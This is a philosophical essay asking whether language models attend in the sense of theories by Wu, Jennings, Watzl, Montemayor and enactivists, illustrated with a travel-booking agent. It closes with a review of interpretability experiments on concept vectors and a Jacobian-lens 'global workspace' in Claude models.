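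Christopher Mole denies that attention can be identified with any process. On his *cognitive unison* theory, a person attends to a task when the processes relevant to it work together and nothing irrelevant is going on. He accepts that full attention is therefore rare. An assistant who booked the flight perfectly while worrying about the father would have given the booking only partial attention, although Wu could say that the invitation guided every step. To apply Mole's theory to a language model, we would need to know what else the network was computing, and we couldn't learn that from the booking alone.

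### The inbox as a language model would handle it

Wu's encyclopedia article gives the concept of attention four parts: a subject (S), a mode such as seeing or remembering, a target, and a response. If the assistant is now a language model, we can fill in the most important parts in at least three ways, depending on how much of the system's activity we consider. The entries for S are only candidates.

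| | One forward pass | A written answer | An agent using tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | The network | The model as it writes the reply | The model and the program that runs its tools |
| X | Tokens in the brother's message | The brother's message | The brother's message, or the news in it |
| Selection | Heads carry information from those tokens to the current position | The message shapes the reply more than the newsletters do | The agent opens the message and changes its plan because of it |
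| Response | Scores for the next token | A warning to the woman | Delaying the booking and contacting her |

A *forward pass* (one run of the network) has the outward form of a Selection Problem, with many tokens as inputs and a vocabulary of possible outputs. But the pass only scores the possible outputs and doesn't itself select one. The outward form also isn't enough for attention, since Wu's examples of selection without attention include a machine that sorts gumballs by size and a neuron that responds to a particular stimulus.

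The text and the network's weights completely determine the scores in a forward pass, so one could object that it can't solve a Selection Problem. *Problems for Selection Problems* (2024), a commentary on Wu's book, describes his Selection Problem as a choice among several causally possible alternatives, which would support this objection. But the commentary also argues that some intentional human actions are causally necessitated and so don't solve Selection Problems. If that is right, an action can be causally determined.

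A written answer is a better candidate, because the brother's message can guide a whole reply and not just one token. To test this, a researcher could replace the stroke with a routine check-up and run the model again. If the warning disappears, and changing the newsletters doesn't have the same effect, then the mention of the stroke caused the warning. That result would establish learned salience, but Wu would also want to know whether the message guided something the model did.

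Wu would not say that the model attended to every message in its input. Henry Taylor has objected that countless background beliefs play a part in any action, so Wu's theory implies far too much attention. Wu answers that most of these beliefs are merely *accessible*, and that only those that actually guide the response count. A newsletter that a language model ignores might likewise be merely accessible. The distinction is less clear inside a transformer, because the softmax gives every available token at least a tiny weight, so anyone who applies Wu's test has to decide how much influence counts as guidance.

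When the model has tools, the choice becomes practical. The woman can't fly to Lisbon and Leeds on the same morning, and the agent can't both buy a non-refundable ticket now and wait for her to reply. It has to do one thing rather than another, even if the network processes the whole inbox at once. The person with two balls and unlimited mental capacity is in the same situation, so the tool-using agent best fits Wu's account.

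The instruction also seems to work as a bias. If the woman asked instead whether anything urgent had come in, a good agent would use the brother's message and ignore the invitation, although the inbox was the same. Experimenters similarly direct people's attention by changing the task. Wu remarks in a note that one can think of an intention as a setting of weights in a neural network. In a language model, the closest counterpart to an intention is the pattern of activity that the instruction produces, since the model's weights don't change between tasks.

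Now suppose the agent opens the brother's message, classes it as unrelated to travel, and books Lisbon without mentioning it. Wu's account suggests that the agent went wrong in how it responded to the message, not in failing to attend to the emergency. In *visual search*, people look for a target among distractors, and Wu says that they select each item in order to compare it with the target. Likewise, if the agent acts at all, it selected the message in order to classify it, and so attended to it. In discussing ethics, Wu similarly says that attending to someone's gender can be harmless or harmful, depending on what the attention is for.

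### Whether the output is an action

Everything so far assumes that the booking is something the agent does, but a critic can reply that it is merely an effect, like a printout. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that learned, probabilistic mappings from inputs to outputs fully characterise how language models operate. For Keshet, the agency needed for moral responsibility requires agents to attribute their actions to themselves and to have intrinsic intentionality, meaning that their states are about things independently of how others interpret them. Keshet thinks language models have only derived intentionality.

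This standard is too high for attention. Wu counts a bee as attending when it chooses a flower, though nobody holds it responsible for choosing the wrong one. A defender can therefore agree with Keshet about responsibility and still say that the agent acts in a more modest sense. Wu understands a reflex as a response with no options to choose between, whereas the agent's response to the same message varies with its instructions and the rest of the inbox. Being describable as a mapping from inputs to outputs doesn't obviously rule out action either, since a complete science of the brain might describe people that way too.

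A defender can also point to Wu's theory that intention is a kind of working memory for what one is doing. Wu imagines erasing this memory in the middle of an action. The person might carry on briefly from momentum but could no longer say what they were trying to do. Researchers could run a version of this experiment on a language model by deleting the instruction, and any plan the model had written, halfway through the booking. If the agent then strayed from the task or stopped, that would be some evidence that the deleted text had functioned as an intention. If it carried on, that might only be because it had worked out the goal from the steps already taken.

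None of this settles what counts as an action. Wu excludes the gumball machine and the single neuron because they don't perform intentional actions. But turning towards a loud bang isn't intentional either, and it still counts as one. The difference is probably that an animal with a mind does the turning. If so, we can't first establish that the agent's booking is an action and then conclude that the agent attends, because whether the booking is an action already depends on what sort of thing the agent is.

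### Whether S does the selecting

Wu holds that the subject attends, not some part of the subject's brain. Suppose a woman grasps a glass, and only a subsystem in her brain registers its width and guides her hand. Then nothing she perceives would guide her action. Wu thinks this would abolish agency, as Henry explains in a 2015 challenge to the theory, also titled *Attention as Selection for Action*. So if she acts, the selection that guides her action must be hers, even though her neurons carry it out.

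Someone who thinks language models have attention can use Wu's argument to say that if the agent booked the flight, then the selection that guided the booking was the agent's, even though attention heads and feed-forward networks carried it out. A critic can argue in the other direction that there are only heads and feed-forward networks, so the agent selects nothing and the booking is not its action. Wu's argument connects action with selection by a subject, but it doesn't establish whether a language model has both or neither.

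*How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) makes a point about inference that gives the critic some support. Seeing involves inferences by the early visual system, but nobody thinks that people themselves make those inferences. Similarly, an ability can involve selection even if whoever has the ability doesn't do the selecting. An attention head that links "hospital" to "father" is therefore not enough to show that the model selects anything.

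Still, the critic shouldn't require a language model to have a separate selector, because human agents may not need one either. Henry asks whether selecting is itself an action. If it is, and every action requires selection, then each selection requires an earlier one and nobody could begin to act. If it is a reflex, the agent plays no part in it. He suggests that Wu would avoid both problems by treating selection as a component of an action, rather than as an action or a reflex in its own right.

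Henry does not think this fully solves Wu's problem, because people can also attend to something for its own sake. He proposes that attention results from a process, guided by the agent's motives, that makes perception fit to guide action. This account would suit transformers better than one in which attention chooses from a fixed set of inputs, because each layer changes the representations that later layers use. But Henry's account still refers to an agent with motives.

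On the least demanding reading, S selects X whenever a process inside S makes X, rather than something else, guide what S as a whole does. A tool-using agent clearly qualifies, and so does a spam filter, which takes in many messages, has learned what to look for, and sends each message to a folder. Defenders of the view could accept that spam filters attend in a very simple way, or require more, such as a lasting goal that can redirect the system when circumstances change. Some philosophers require much more than that, including priorities that belong to the subject.

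Researchers who test bees don't face this problem, because they assume that a bee is a subject and ask only what it attends to. Wu's condition, which begins "If S selects", also assumes a subject. With a language model, it is disputed whether there is a suitable S, and changing the messages in the inbox won't settle that.

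## The view that attention needs a subject with priorities of its own

Several philosophers hold that attention needs a subject, and that the priorities must be the subject's own. They would say that a spam filter doesn't attend to anything because, although it gives some messages priority over others, it has no stake in which messages arrive. If they are right, an AI agent could book a woman's travel perfectly, and even warn her about her father's stroke, without attending to any message.

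### Jennings on directing one's own mind

Carolyn Dicey Jennings, in *The Attending Mind*, defines attention as "mental prioritization by a subject". She says most other philosophers define it by what it is like or what it is for, whereas she defines it by its source. Selection isn't enough for attention on her view, because a coffee filter selects the liquid from the grounds without attending to anything. Like Wu, she denies that a single neuron attends, because what it selects need not affect what the animal does. Adding a second neuron after the first doesn't produce attention either, just as pouring the coffee through a second filter wouldn't.

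Jennings uses "subject" to mean a source of change, as opposed to an object, which receives change and passes it on. One of her examples is a child who looks away from a marshmallow to avoid eating it. In *The death and rebirth of attention*, an essay for a general audience, she explains that people get their first interests from evolution and upbringing. When two interests conflict, a person can make an effort to "press the scales" in favour of one. Jennings thinks neurons and genes do not fully determine this power.

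She offers three kinds of evidence for such a subject. People experience themselves making an effort, observers can often distinguish effortful from effortless behaviour, and neuroscientists and physiologists find a corresponding difference in the brain and body. She accepts that the experience could be an illusion, which is one reason she wants the other evidence. But the other evidence supports only a difference between effortful and effortless processes, and both might consist entirely of neurons affecting one another.

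A critic of language models could argue that a model never influences the outcome itself, because its input text and weights fix the probabilities of its outputs. But a complete science of the brain might describe the child in a similar way, so the argument works only if people have a power that such a description would leave out.

It is also unclear how much this power would explain. Suppose one child looks away from the marshmallow and another eats it. If we say that the first child used the power, we still have to explain why the second didn't. Perhaps the first cared more about a later reward, or had learned that looking away helps, in which case the caring or the learning explains the difference. If there is no further explanation, saying that the subject did it only redescribes the effort.

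The appeal to a subject is more useful when read as a requirement that the whole organism, not just one of its parts, does the prioritising. Researchers can test whether a language model's goal can shape processing throughout the network and override the influence of, say, a clause in capital letters. If it can, the model might meet that requirement.

Jennings also argues that action does not require attention. So even if booking a flight is something the agent does, we could not conclude, as Wu would, that the agent attended to the invitation.

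### Watzl on the order of a mind

Sebastian Watzl is more interested in how a subject's mental states relate to one another. In *Structures of the Mind*, a Brains Blog post introducing his 2017 book *Structuring Mind*, he imagines someone thinking about attention while dimly seeing the colour of a window, hearing music, wanting more coffee and worrying about something. He compares these states to the stories in a newspaper. For him, attention is the layout rather than another story, and it puts some stories on the front page and others in the small print. To attend is to regulate this *priority structure* by moving states up or down or keeping them where they are.

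The basic relation in the structure is "has at least as much priority as", which Watzl models on weak preference in economics. If seeing the page has at least as much priority as hearing the music, but not the reverse, seeing the page has strict priority. If the relation holds in both directions, the two states have equal priority. Watzl can therefore describe both a narrow focus, with one state above all the rest, and the diffuse attention of someone taking in their surroundings on holiday. Several states can also share the top place, as he thinks they do when people track several moving objects at once.

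Attention weights also put tokens in an order, but a head with equal weights doesn't necessarily have a flat priority structure, because Watzl distinguishes flat priorities from having none. A person who is indifferent between all their options differs from a creature that has no preferences because it has no psychological states, as he suggests may be true of earthworms. We can't tell from a row of equal weights which of these a model resembles. A priority structure must order the subject's mental states, not steps in processing inside the subject, and this is the premise that could exclude language models.

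Watzl is inclined to think that a state belongs to the subject partly because a single net of priority relations connects it to the subject's other states. A defender of language models could therefore look for such a net without first proving that there is a subject. The attention heads don't provide one, because each has its own weights and they share no common ordering. A better candidate would be a set of representations that compete to influence whatever the model does next. Even finding such a net would not settle the matter, since it is only part of what makes a state the subject's. Watzl also thinks that any definition of priority in more basic terms will face counterexamples or be circular, so he offers no checklist that we could apply to a machine.

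In *Earthworms, Google servers, and an important kind of freedom*, Watzl argues that attention frees an animal from having to react in the same way to the same stimulus. He rejects the idea that its purpose is to protect a limited brain from too much information, since earthworms would then need attention more than people do. In his view earthworms have no attention and so cannot vary their response. A bumblebee is more flexible because its behaviour depends both on what is happening around it and on what it currently wants. It discriminates the colours of flowers more finely when it can expect a large reward of nectar, and less finely when a spider is lurking.

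Watzl argues that someone with the processing power of all Google's servers would need attention more than ever, because information is useless until it is organised. Augustine, whom Jennings quotes, thought that God, unlike people, sees everything without turning his attention from one thing to another. Watzl, like Wu, gives us no reason to deny that a transformer attends just because it works in parallel.

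Watzl compares attending to swimming in a strong current. Salient things are the current, and the subject's intentions, desires and judgments are the swimmer's effort. In the travel agent's case, the word "stroke" seems to act as the current and the instruction to book travel as the effort. But the instruction comes from the woman, unlike the bee's hunger, which is a change in the bee itself. To count as the agent's active contribution, the instruction would have to produce something in the agent that works like a desire or an intention of its own.

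Archer, in *Salience and what matters*, thinks that even attention we don't deliberately direct can belong to the subject. She imagines someone so struck by a blind date's good looks that they don't notice the date being rude to the waiter. We criticise the person for failing to notice, even though nobody can simply decide to notice something. Archer's explanation is that a person's attention in such cases is partly an evaluation of what matters, which grows out of their wider outlook and which they can revise.

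On this view, learned salience is not enough for a model to have priorities. Capital letters might distort its answer without the model judging them important. A warning about the stroke is a better sign of priorities, especially if the model also picks out emergencies in unrelated tasks, can explain why they matter, and changes its response when given a good reason. That pattern would be evidence that the model has something that works like a settled view of what matters. It would not show that the model is conscious, and Archer is mainly concerned with salience that involves conscious awareness.

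### Montemayor on needs

Priorities might also come from needs. Montemayor defines attention as the selective capacity that tracks what is relevant to an agent's "representational and cognitive needs". Cognitive needs are the conditions an agent must meet and the problems it must solve to maintain its well-being by improving its abilities and becoming more independent. People rank these needs by how much they value them, and also have biological and emotional needs.

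For Montemayor, intelligence therefore involves finding out which problems are worth solving, not just solving those that others set. His example is Huckleberry Finn, who believes it is wrong to help Jim escape from slavery but does so anyway. Jim's dignity is more salient to Huck than his own belief about what is right. A system that efficiently pursued a fixed goal would have no comparable way to discover that the goal was wrong.

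Montemayor doesn't think any of this requires conscious experience, such as what it is like to see a colour or feel pain. He argues that attention can occur without such experience, so a machine with attention would be genuinely intelligent even if it felt nothing. He is more doubtful that moral agency is possible without experience, because it involves empathy and other emotional capacities that may require experience.

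Montemayor distinguishes two ways a machine could equal human intelligence. A system with *extensionally equivalent intelligence* does as well as people or better, but only simulates intelligence, because it isn't guided by motives or needs of its own. A system with *intensionally equivalent intelligence* succeeds because it is motivated to attend to things to satisfy its own needs. The two could have identical success rates. In 2023, he wrote that one could argue that all existing AI was "in the best of cases" of the extensional kind. AI systems have become far more capable since then, but that alone doesn't make their intelligence intensionally equivalent, because the distinction concerns why a system succeeds, not how often.

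Montemayor writes that AI agents will lack the needs that attention serves unless they become attentive and curious in the way people are. But on his definition, a system attends only if it has needs. This isn't necessarily a vicious circle, because attention and needs could develop together, as they may in a child. Still, we can't use either one as an independent test for the other. Researchers can look for a tendency to seek out new information and new problems in a model, but if curiosity also has to serve the model's own needs, finding that tendency won't settle whether the model is curious.

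Nothing in the definition of a cognitive need restricts it to living things. An AI agent on a long task has to keep its notes accurate or it can't carry on, which looks like a representational need. A critic could reply that the agent needs accurate notes only as a car needs petrol, to do something that people want from it. Montemayor's reference to well-being suggests that failure must be bad for the agent itself. That makes his claim that consciousness is unnecessary harder to defend, because philosophers disagree about whether anything can be good or bad for a being that feels nothing. He could answer that an agent's well-being consists in having and developing its capacities, but then he would need to explain why a machine doesn't gain well-being as its capacities grow.

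### Whether a model's goals can be its own

The training objective is a poor candidate for a model's priority. Developers use it only during training, to measure how well a network predicts the next token and adjust its weights. It explains how the model came to treat some information as important, but the finished model doesn't consult or pursue it while reading an inbox.

A goal that an agent holds over a long task is a better candidate, because it can affect which messages the agent opens, what it ignores and what it returns to after an interruption. One could object that the goal belongs to the woman who set it, but people also attend to things in the service of other people's goals. A proofreader may search a manual for misplaced commas without caring about either. Someone who thinks attention needs a subject with its own priorities can reply that the proofreader has their own reason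 for doing the job, such as earning a living. So having someone else's goal doesn't rule out attention, but it may not be enough for attention either.

The best candidates for a model's own priorities are the dispositions it brings to every task. If the agent interrupts the booking to warn the woman about her father, it acts on a priority that was not in her instructions. If it refuses to forge a medical certificate to get her a refund, something has outweighed her request. Developers may have trained these dispositions into the model, but on Jennings's account people don't choose their first interests either.

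Jennings thinks people can use attention to reshape the interests they started with. A model can change course during a task, partly because the text it reads includes its earlier reasoning, but its weights normally stay the same, so it starts the next task with the same dispositions. This lack of lasting change seems a more serious obstacle to calling the model's priorities its own than the fact that someone else put them there.

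### The enactive view

*Enactivism* is a family of theories according to which minds arise from what living things do to sustain themselves in their surroundings. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) use three conditions from earlier enactive work to decide whether a language model is an agent. The model must create and maintain itself as a distinct individual. This process must give it norms, so that some things are good for it and others bad. And it must regulate its interaction with its environment according to those norms.

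A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism makes its parts and the membrane around them, which is why sugar is good for it and poison is bad, and it moves itself towards the sugar. The third condition matters because something can go well for an individual without being its own action, as when a patient benefits from a nurse's care.

Barandiaran and Almendros argue that ChatGPT is not a product of its own activity and does not generate its own goals. They think it also partly fails a third condition for agency, which is being the origin and sustained source of its interaction with the world. They call it a "library-that-talks". They acknowledge that language models would readily qualify as agents under theories that treat minds as information processors, so their argument depends on rejecting those theories. Some of their claims about the weaknesses of AI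 agents are out of date, but the argument doesn't depend on how well the agents perform.

Barandiaran and Almendros hold that norms can arise from habits as well as from biology. Habits strengthen themselves through use and together make up a person's identity. Their example is a philosopher struggling to write a good paper about GPT. This goal isn't simply a means of staying alive, because it belongs to a network of interests and plans that helps preserve the person's identity as a philosopher. So even on this view, a machine might have norms of its own if its activity sustained something comparable.

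In ordinary use, a language model's activity leaves a trace only in the accumulating text. Barandiaran and Almendros compare GPT to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and uses notes and photographs to regain the agency he has lost. The comparison could also support the opposing view. The hero already has a living body and a past, but if notes can restore his agency, they might give a model some of what it lacks. If an agent kept notes for months, acted on them, and revised them in light of what happened, its way of working would partly sustain itself, and would end if someone deleted the notes.

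Such an agent would still depend on a company to run its servers. That can't disqualify it, though, because human habits also depend on outside support. *Attention is all they need* (González de la Torre, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran, 2024) gives the example of a smoker who has a daughter and then has fewer chances to smoke at home, so the habit may eventually break down. The paper treats attention as a selective relation between a whole agent and its environment. How the agent is organised determines what is relevant to it, which is why the internet offers little information to someone who doesn't know how to use it.

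Most of the paper by González de la Torre and colleagues is about apps that capture people's attention with notifications and unpredictable rewards. They argue that other theories of attention can't explain what is wrong with this, because a person absorbed in scrolling may be attending coherently. On their account, the habit is bad when it threatens the network of habits that makes up the person. That is a good reason to include norms in an account of harmful attention, but it doesn't follow that nothing can attend without them. They also describe the present as an era of "machine attention-abundance" and expect a battle to capture the attention of digital assistants. They don't argue in the paper that language models can't attend. To reach that conclusion, we have to combine their account of attention with the argument that language models aren't agents.

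The crucial premise is that nothing can be relevant to a system unless its own continued existence, or that of its habits, is at risk. If a woman's body and habits became indestructible overnight, her survival would no longer depend on what she did, but she could still look for her glasses, and it would be strange to deny that she was attending as she looked. An enactivist might reply that she could do this only because she had developed as a vulnerable creature. That may be true, but it is a claim about how attention arises, not what it is, so it would make attention unlikely in a system with a very different history, but not impossible.

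### Intentional control, joint attention and the functionalist reply

In a 2024 review, Zhao and colleagues compared people and transformers more directly. They described human attention as people deliberately directing their mental resources in line with their beliefs and goals. They found it unclear whether the results of transformer attention match what an agent would consider important.

Zhao and colleagues' other contrast is *joint attention*, in which people attend to something together. Young children follow other people's eyes, and someone who wants to share attention may look back and forth between an object and a companion. Zhao and colleagues regard joint attention as a foundation of language and cooperation, and they say that the transformer-based systems of cooperating agents they looked at did not explicitly incorporate it.

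This is weaker than saying that transformers can't have it, because a network can learn abilities that nobody built in. The review is also dated, since it discusses models from the generation of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. In *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness*, Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues cite more recent evidence that artificial agents cooperate better when they model their own attention, and say that the largest models show emergent control over attention. If so, we can no longer infer from the architecture that the models lack intentional control, and the question becomes what kind of control they have.

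Keshet thinks that a model's outputs have meaning only for others, and he would deny that any such control makes the model a morally responsible agent. His 2026 paper illustrates this kind of meaning with a thermometer. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature has malfunctioned, but it isn't mistaken in the way that a person who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard is. He adds that a model may assert in one conversation that people ought to keep promises and justify breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two positions or treat either as binding.

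Functionalists reply that a state is mental because of its causal role, whatever it is made of. A desire, roughly, is whatever makes an agent seek something, guides its choices in the light of its beliefs, and subsides when the agent gets what it wanted. If states in a language model played the right roles, the model would have desires, and there would be no further question about whether they were really its own. Keshet answers that matching inputs and outputs does not show that a system's states mean anything to it. This is a good objection to anyone who relies on performance alone, but functionalists also care about how a system's internal states affect one another. Keshet mostly responds to them by repeating that functional organisation is not enough without intrinsic meaning. His example of the promises is more useful, because researchers can check whether a model notices such conflicts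 and resolves them.

On his blog, The Splintered Mind, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines two systems that share all the psychological functions we associate with consciousness, such as flexible learning and the pursuit of long-term goals. He accepts that only one might be conscious, but he thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who says so. The same seems reasonable for attention. If a model had stable priorities that organised its processing, settled conflicts and could change for good reasons, a critic would have to explain why it still didn't attend. But the functionalist first has to establish that the model works this way, and a correctly booked flight is weak evidence that it does.

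## Whether models can control what they represent

A person can picture the sea while copying out a shopping list, and nobody who reads the list will know. If a language model can do something similar, an instruction can change what the model represents as well as what it writes. *Directed modulation* means raising or lowering an internal representation in response to an instruction or incentive. Researchers at Anthropic have been looking for it in Claude since 2025.

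### Thinking about aquariums

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey (2025) told Claude models to write a particular sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In other trials, he told them not to think about the word. The models wrote the same sentence in both conditions, so any difference had to be inside the network.

To find it, he needed to know what a representation of aquariums looks like in the residual stream. He gave the model the request "Tell me about aquariums" and recorded the stream just before the reply. He did the same for 100 other words and subtracted their average, which left a *concept vector*, a direction that stands for aquariums in particular. He then compared this vector with the stream at each token of the copied sentence, using

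cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where a · b is the dot product of the two vectors and |a| and |b| are their lengths. Vectors that point the same way score 1 and vectors at right angles score 0, however long they are. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a dot product of 24 and are each 5 long, so their similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. As a baseline, Lindsey used the concept vectors of other unrelated words.

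Every model represented the word above the baseline when told to think about it, and less strongly when told not to. Most models still represented the word somewhat in the second case. The effect spiked at certain tokens, with no obvious pattern, and varied a good deal with the sentence and the word. The gap between the two instructions was typically larger in older and less capable models, so we can't assume that this kind of control grows with general ability.

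Incentives worked about as well as instructions. The model represented the word more strongly with the prompt "If you think about aquariums, you will be rewarded" than with a prompt that replaced the reward with punishment.

To test whether the models were only reacting to the positive or negative wording around "aquariums", Lindsey gave Claude Opus 4.1 pairs of prompts such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums". He also promised a reward if he, rather than the model, thought about aquariums while the model wrote. These prompts produced a much smaller gap between the positive and negative versions, or none. The effect therefore seems to depend on the model being the one that is supposed to do the thinking, which is hard to explain if the models are simply reacting to a striking word.

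The models also differed in the final layer, where a representation can affect the choice of the next token. In the Claude 3 models, the word's representation was still above the baseline there, which Lindsey compares to a "motor impulse", as if the model were on the verge of saying the word. In Opus 4.1, the representation had faded to the baseline by that layer, so it was effectively silent. Lindsey suggests that a more capable model may predict the next word in the sentence with more confidence, and that this prediction may outweigh everything else in the final layer. The fading therefore need not mean that the model was keeping a thought to itself.

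His proposed explanation involves attention heads. Some heads probably attend to earlier tokens fairly indiscriminately, which would carry "aquariums" forward under either instruction. To explain the difference between the two instructions' effects, he suggests that another circuit computes how "attention-worthy" a token or sentence is and records the result in the keys, which affects how strongly heads attend to it. If he is right, the instruction sets the attention weights indirectly. But he has not traced this circuit, and he suspects that it developed for a different purpose, to get the model to *talk* about a topic when someone asks it to.

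Lindsey adds that he used few prompt templates, that a concept vector may carry meanings besides the intended one, and that the Claude models differ in too many ways for anyone to say why one did better than another. He also points out that a model could control a representation in this way without being aware of it.

Ji-An and colleagues had already studied this kind of control with a different method. They picked a direction in a model's internal activity and showed the model examples labeled by where each fell along that direction. Models learned from these examples alone to report where their own activity fell along the direction and to shift it. Lindsey thinks the shift is some evidence of intentional control. But he worries that, because the task called for text resembling the examples with a certain label, the shift might come from the model preparing to write such text, even in trials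 where the experimenters supplied the words. He explicitly told his own models that they need not write anything about aquariums, but he concedes that this only reduces the problem.

### The Jacobian lens and the J-space

Lindsey had to choose a word in advance and then look for it. In July 2026, he and other Anthropic researchers published a method that doesn't require this, called the *Jacobian lens*, which reads off whatever a model is ready to put into words (Gurnee et al., *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*).

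The method starts from a small nudge. If we change the residual stream slightly at some layer and position, the change passes through the remaining layers and alters the stream at the final layer, both at that position and at later ones. A *Jacobian* is a table that records how much each number in the final vector changes for a small change in each number of the earlier one. Gurnee and colleagues computed these tables for a thousand passages and averaged them, which gives one table for each layer:

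J = average of (change in final stream at t′) / (change in stream at t), for all t′ at or after t

The averaging is essential because, in a single passage, a nudge might lead to the word "orange" for reasons peculiar to that passage. If the nudge makes "orange" more likely on average across very different passages, it probably corresponds to the model being ready to say "orange" when the occasion arises.

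To read the stream h at some layer, the researchers multiply it by J and then apply the model's usual last steps, which rescale the result and turn it into a score for every token:

lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(Jh))

where U is the model's own output table. Suppose, in a toy network with two-number vectors, that h is (2, 1) and that the output table scores "wall" by the first number and "orange" by the second. If we skip J and the rescaling, as an older method called the logit lens skips J, "wall" gets 73% and "orange" 27%. Now let J have the rows (0, 1) and (1, 1). Then Jh is (1, 3), and "orange" gets 88%. The older method assumes that a direction means the same thing in every layer, whereas J corrects for the way the later layers transform it.

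Each token in the vocabulary thus has its own direction at each layer. There are more tokens than numbers in the residual stream, so we could build any vector by mixing enough of these directions. The *J-space* is therefore limited to the vectors we can build from only a few of them, usually 25 at most, in positive amounts. The J-space component of the residual stream never accounts for more than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity. It carries readable content only from about 38% to 92% of the way through the network. Before that the readouts are mostly noise, and after it they turn into predictions of the next token.

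The lens can show only single tokens, so "blackmail" shows up as "black", and a concept that no single token expresses may not show up at all. The lens also doesn't show how the concepts fit together. For example, "spider", "legs" and "eight" could be part of many different thoughts.

### Holding something in mind on request

The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the top word in the lens was "orange" over a range of layers. Other layers had "fruit", "imagine", "thinking" and "focused". In the last few layers, "edly", the next piece of "crookedly", replaced these words.

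When the researchers asked the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence about a painting, the lens showed "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". The model had apparently squared the three and then subtracted two as it copied. When they asked it to count the characters in each line of a passage, "forty" appeared in the lens at the end of a 40-character line.

Over many trials, the target almost never appeared in the lens when the prompt did not mention it. It appeared often when the prompt told the model to think about it, and more often in larger models. When the prompt told the model to ignore it, it still appeared, but less often. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares this to how hard people find it not to think about a white bear.

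In an appendix, Gurnee and colleagues report an experiment that makes the control look weaker. Prompts that merely mentioned the target, with no instruction, put it at the top of the lens in most trials, and a direct instruction to focus on it added only a little. With prompts like "whatever you do, do not think about X", the target appeared about as often as it did after a bare mention. So most of the apparent instruction-following in the citrus experiment could be *priming*, the tendency of a word to bring its meaning to mind regardless of intent.

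The models still show some control in this comparison. In every model, the target appeared far less often when the prompt called it irrelevant to the task than when the prompt merely mentioned it. Claude could apparently represent a concept less if the prompt gave it a reason to disregard the concept, but not if the prompt simply forbade the thought. The measure may also hide some ability to strengthen a representation, because it counts a trial as a success if the target ranks first at any layer and any position, however briefly. Lindsey's measure averages the strength of a representation over the whole sentence, so it would distinguish a brief appearance from a sustained one.

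Priming can't explain another of their experiments, because the prompt never named the target. The researchers showed the model the same passage after two different questions. In the first, they asked it to predict the next word, which was an adjective, and in the second, they asked what part of speech the next word would be. The word "adjective" appeared in the lens while the model read the passage after the second question, but not after the first. The model must have been sensitive to the grammar in both cases, since it correctly supplied an adjective in the first. The question seems to have determined whether the part of speech was available for the model to name.

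This closely resembles the way psychologists direct people's attention by changing the task.

A further experiment shows a limit to this control. When researchers told the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was in Python, "Python" rose sharply in the lens, but the model did not misread the code. They checked this with a separate measure of whether the network was treating the code as Python, from which they had removed the part that overlaps with the J-space. Real Python, and the real counterparts in similar tests with verb tense, parts of speech and capital letters, moved such measures by three to six standard deviations, whereas the instruction to imagine moved them by about one at most.

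### What depends on the workspace

A readout of "orange" or "seven" could be a by-product that influences nothing. To test this, the researchers changed the contents of the J-space and checked whether the model's answers changed. They measured how strongly the residual stream pointed along the directions for two words, swapped the two amounts, and left the rest of the stream unchanged.

In one test the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while it read the question.

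| Task | Usual answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway | Yes | Yes |

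The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks, but it made a difference only when the model had to name the language or reason from it. Writing Spanish evidently relies on other representations of the same fact. So finding a concept in the workspace does not show that the model is using it there.

Line lengths gave a similar result. Claude has to track the length of a line to break it in the right place, but no number appeared in the lens while it did so. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared and Claude answered "46". Changing the forties to the sixties in the J-space changed the answer to "65" but had no effect on where Claude broke its lines. The count seems to have been there all along but to have entered the workspace only when someone asked for it.

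The J-space also carries intermediate steps. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answers "8", and "spider" appears in the lens before it answers. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the model answered "6". Across 50 such questions, these swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The researchers swapped one item for another in questions about countries, months, animals and numbers. The answer changed as expected in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none of 48 with numbers. Either the model works with small numbers somewhere else, or the lens does not capture how it represents them.

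Finally, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-space directions at every position. Claude could still write fluently, judge the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions. Under the heaviest version of this intervention, its score on questions with a hidden intermediate step fell to almost zero. It did much better at mathematical word problems if it could write out its working, presumably because it could then read intermediate results from the text instead of holding them in the workspace.

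### How much it holds

If the J-space works like human attention, it should have limited room. On average, about 25 token directions are active in it at once, but several may belong to one idea. To estimate the number of ideas, Gurnee and colleagues had the model read long lists of words. When the words were unrelated, about six of those the model had already read were present in the J-space at any moment, counting all the workspace layers together, and only one or two in a single layer. Older words dropped out as new ones came in.

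When the model read a list of animals, nearly all 80 animals in the family appeared in its representations within the first few items, including animals it had not read yet. It was evidently representing the category rather than remembering the list. When the list switched to colours, the animals were mostly gone after one colour. People can also take in far more things when they can treat them as a group, as William Hamilton observed with marbles.

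The researchers also gave the model two silent tasks at once. It could represent citrus fruits and farm animals together, and both appeared at the same token about as often as chance would predict. But a concept and a sum interfered with each other. They almost never appeared at the same token, and the answer to the sum reached the top of the lens in 72% of trials, down from 95% when the model had only the sum to do. The drop is moderate, but it affects the harder task, as often happens when people do two things at once.

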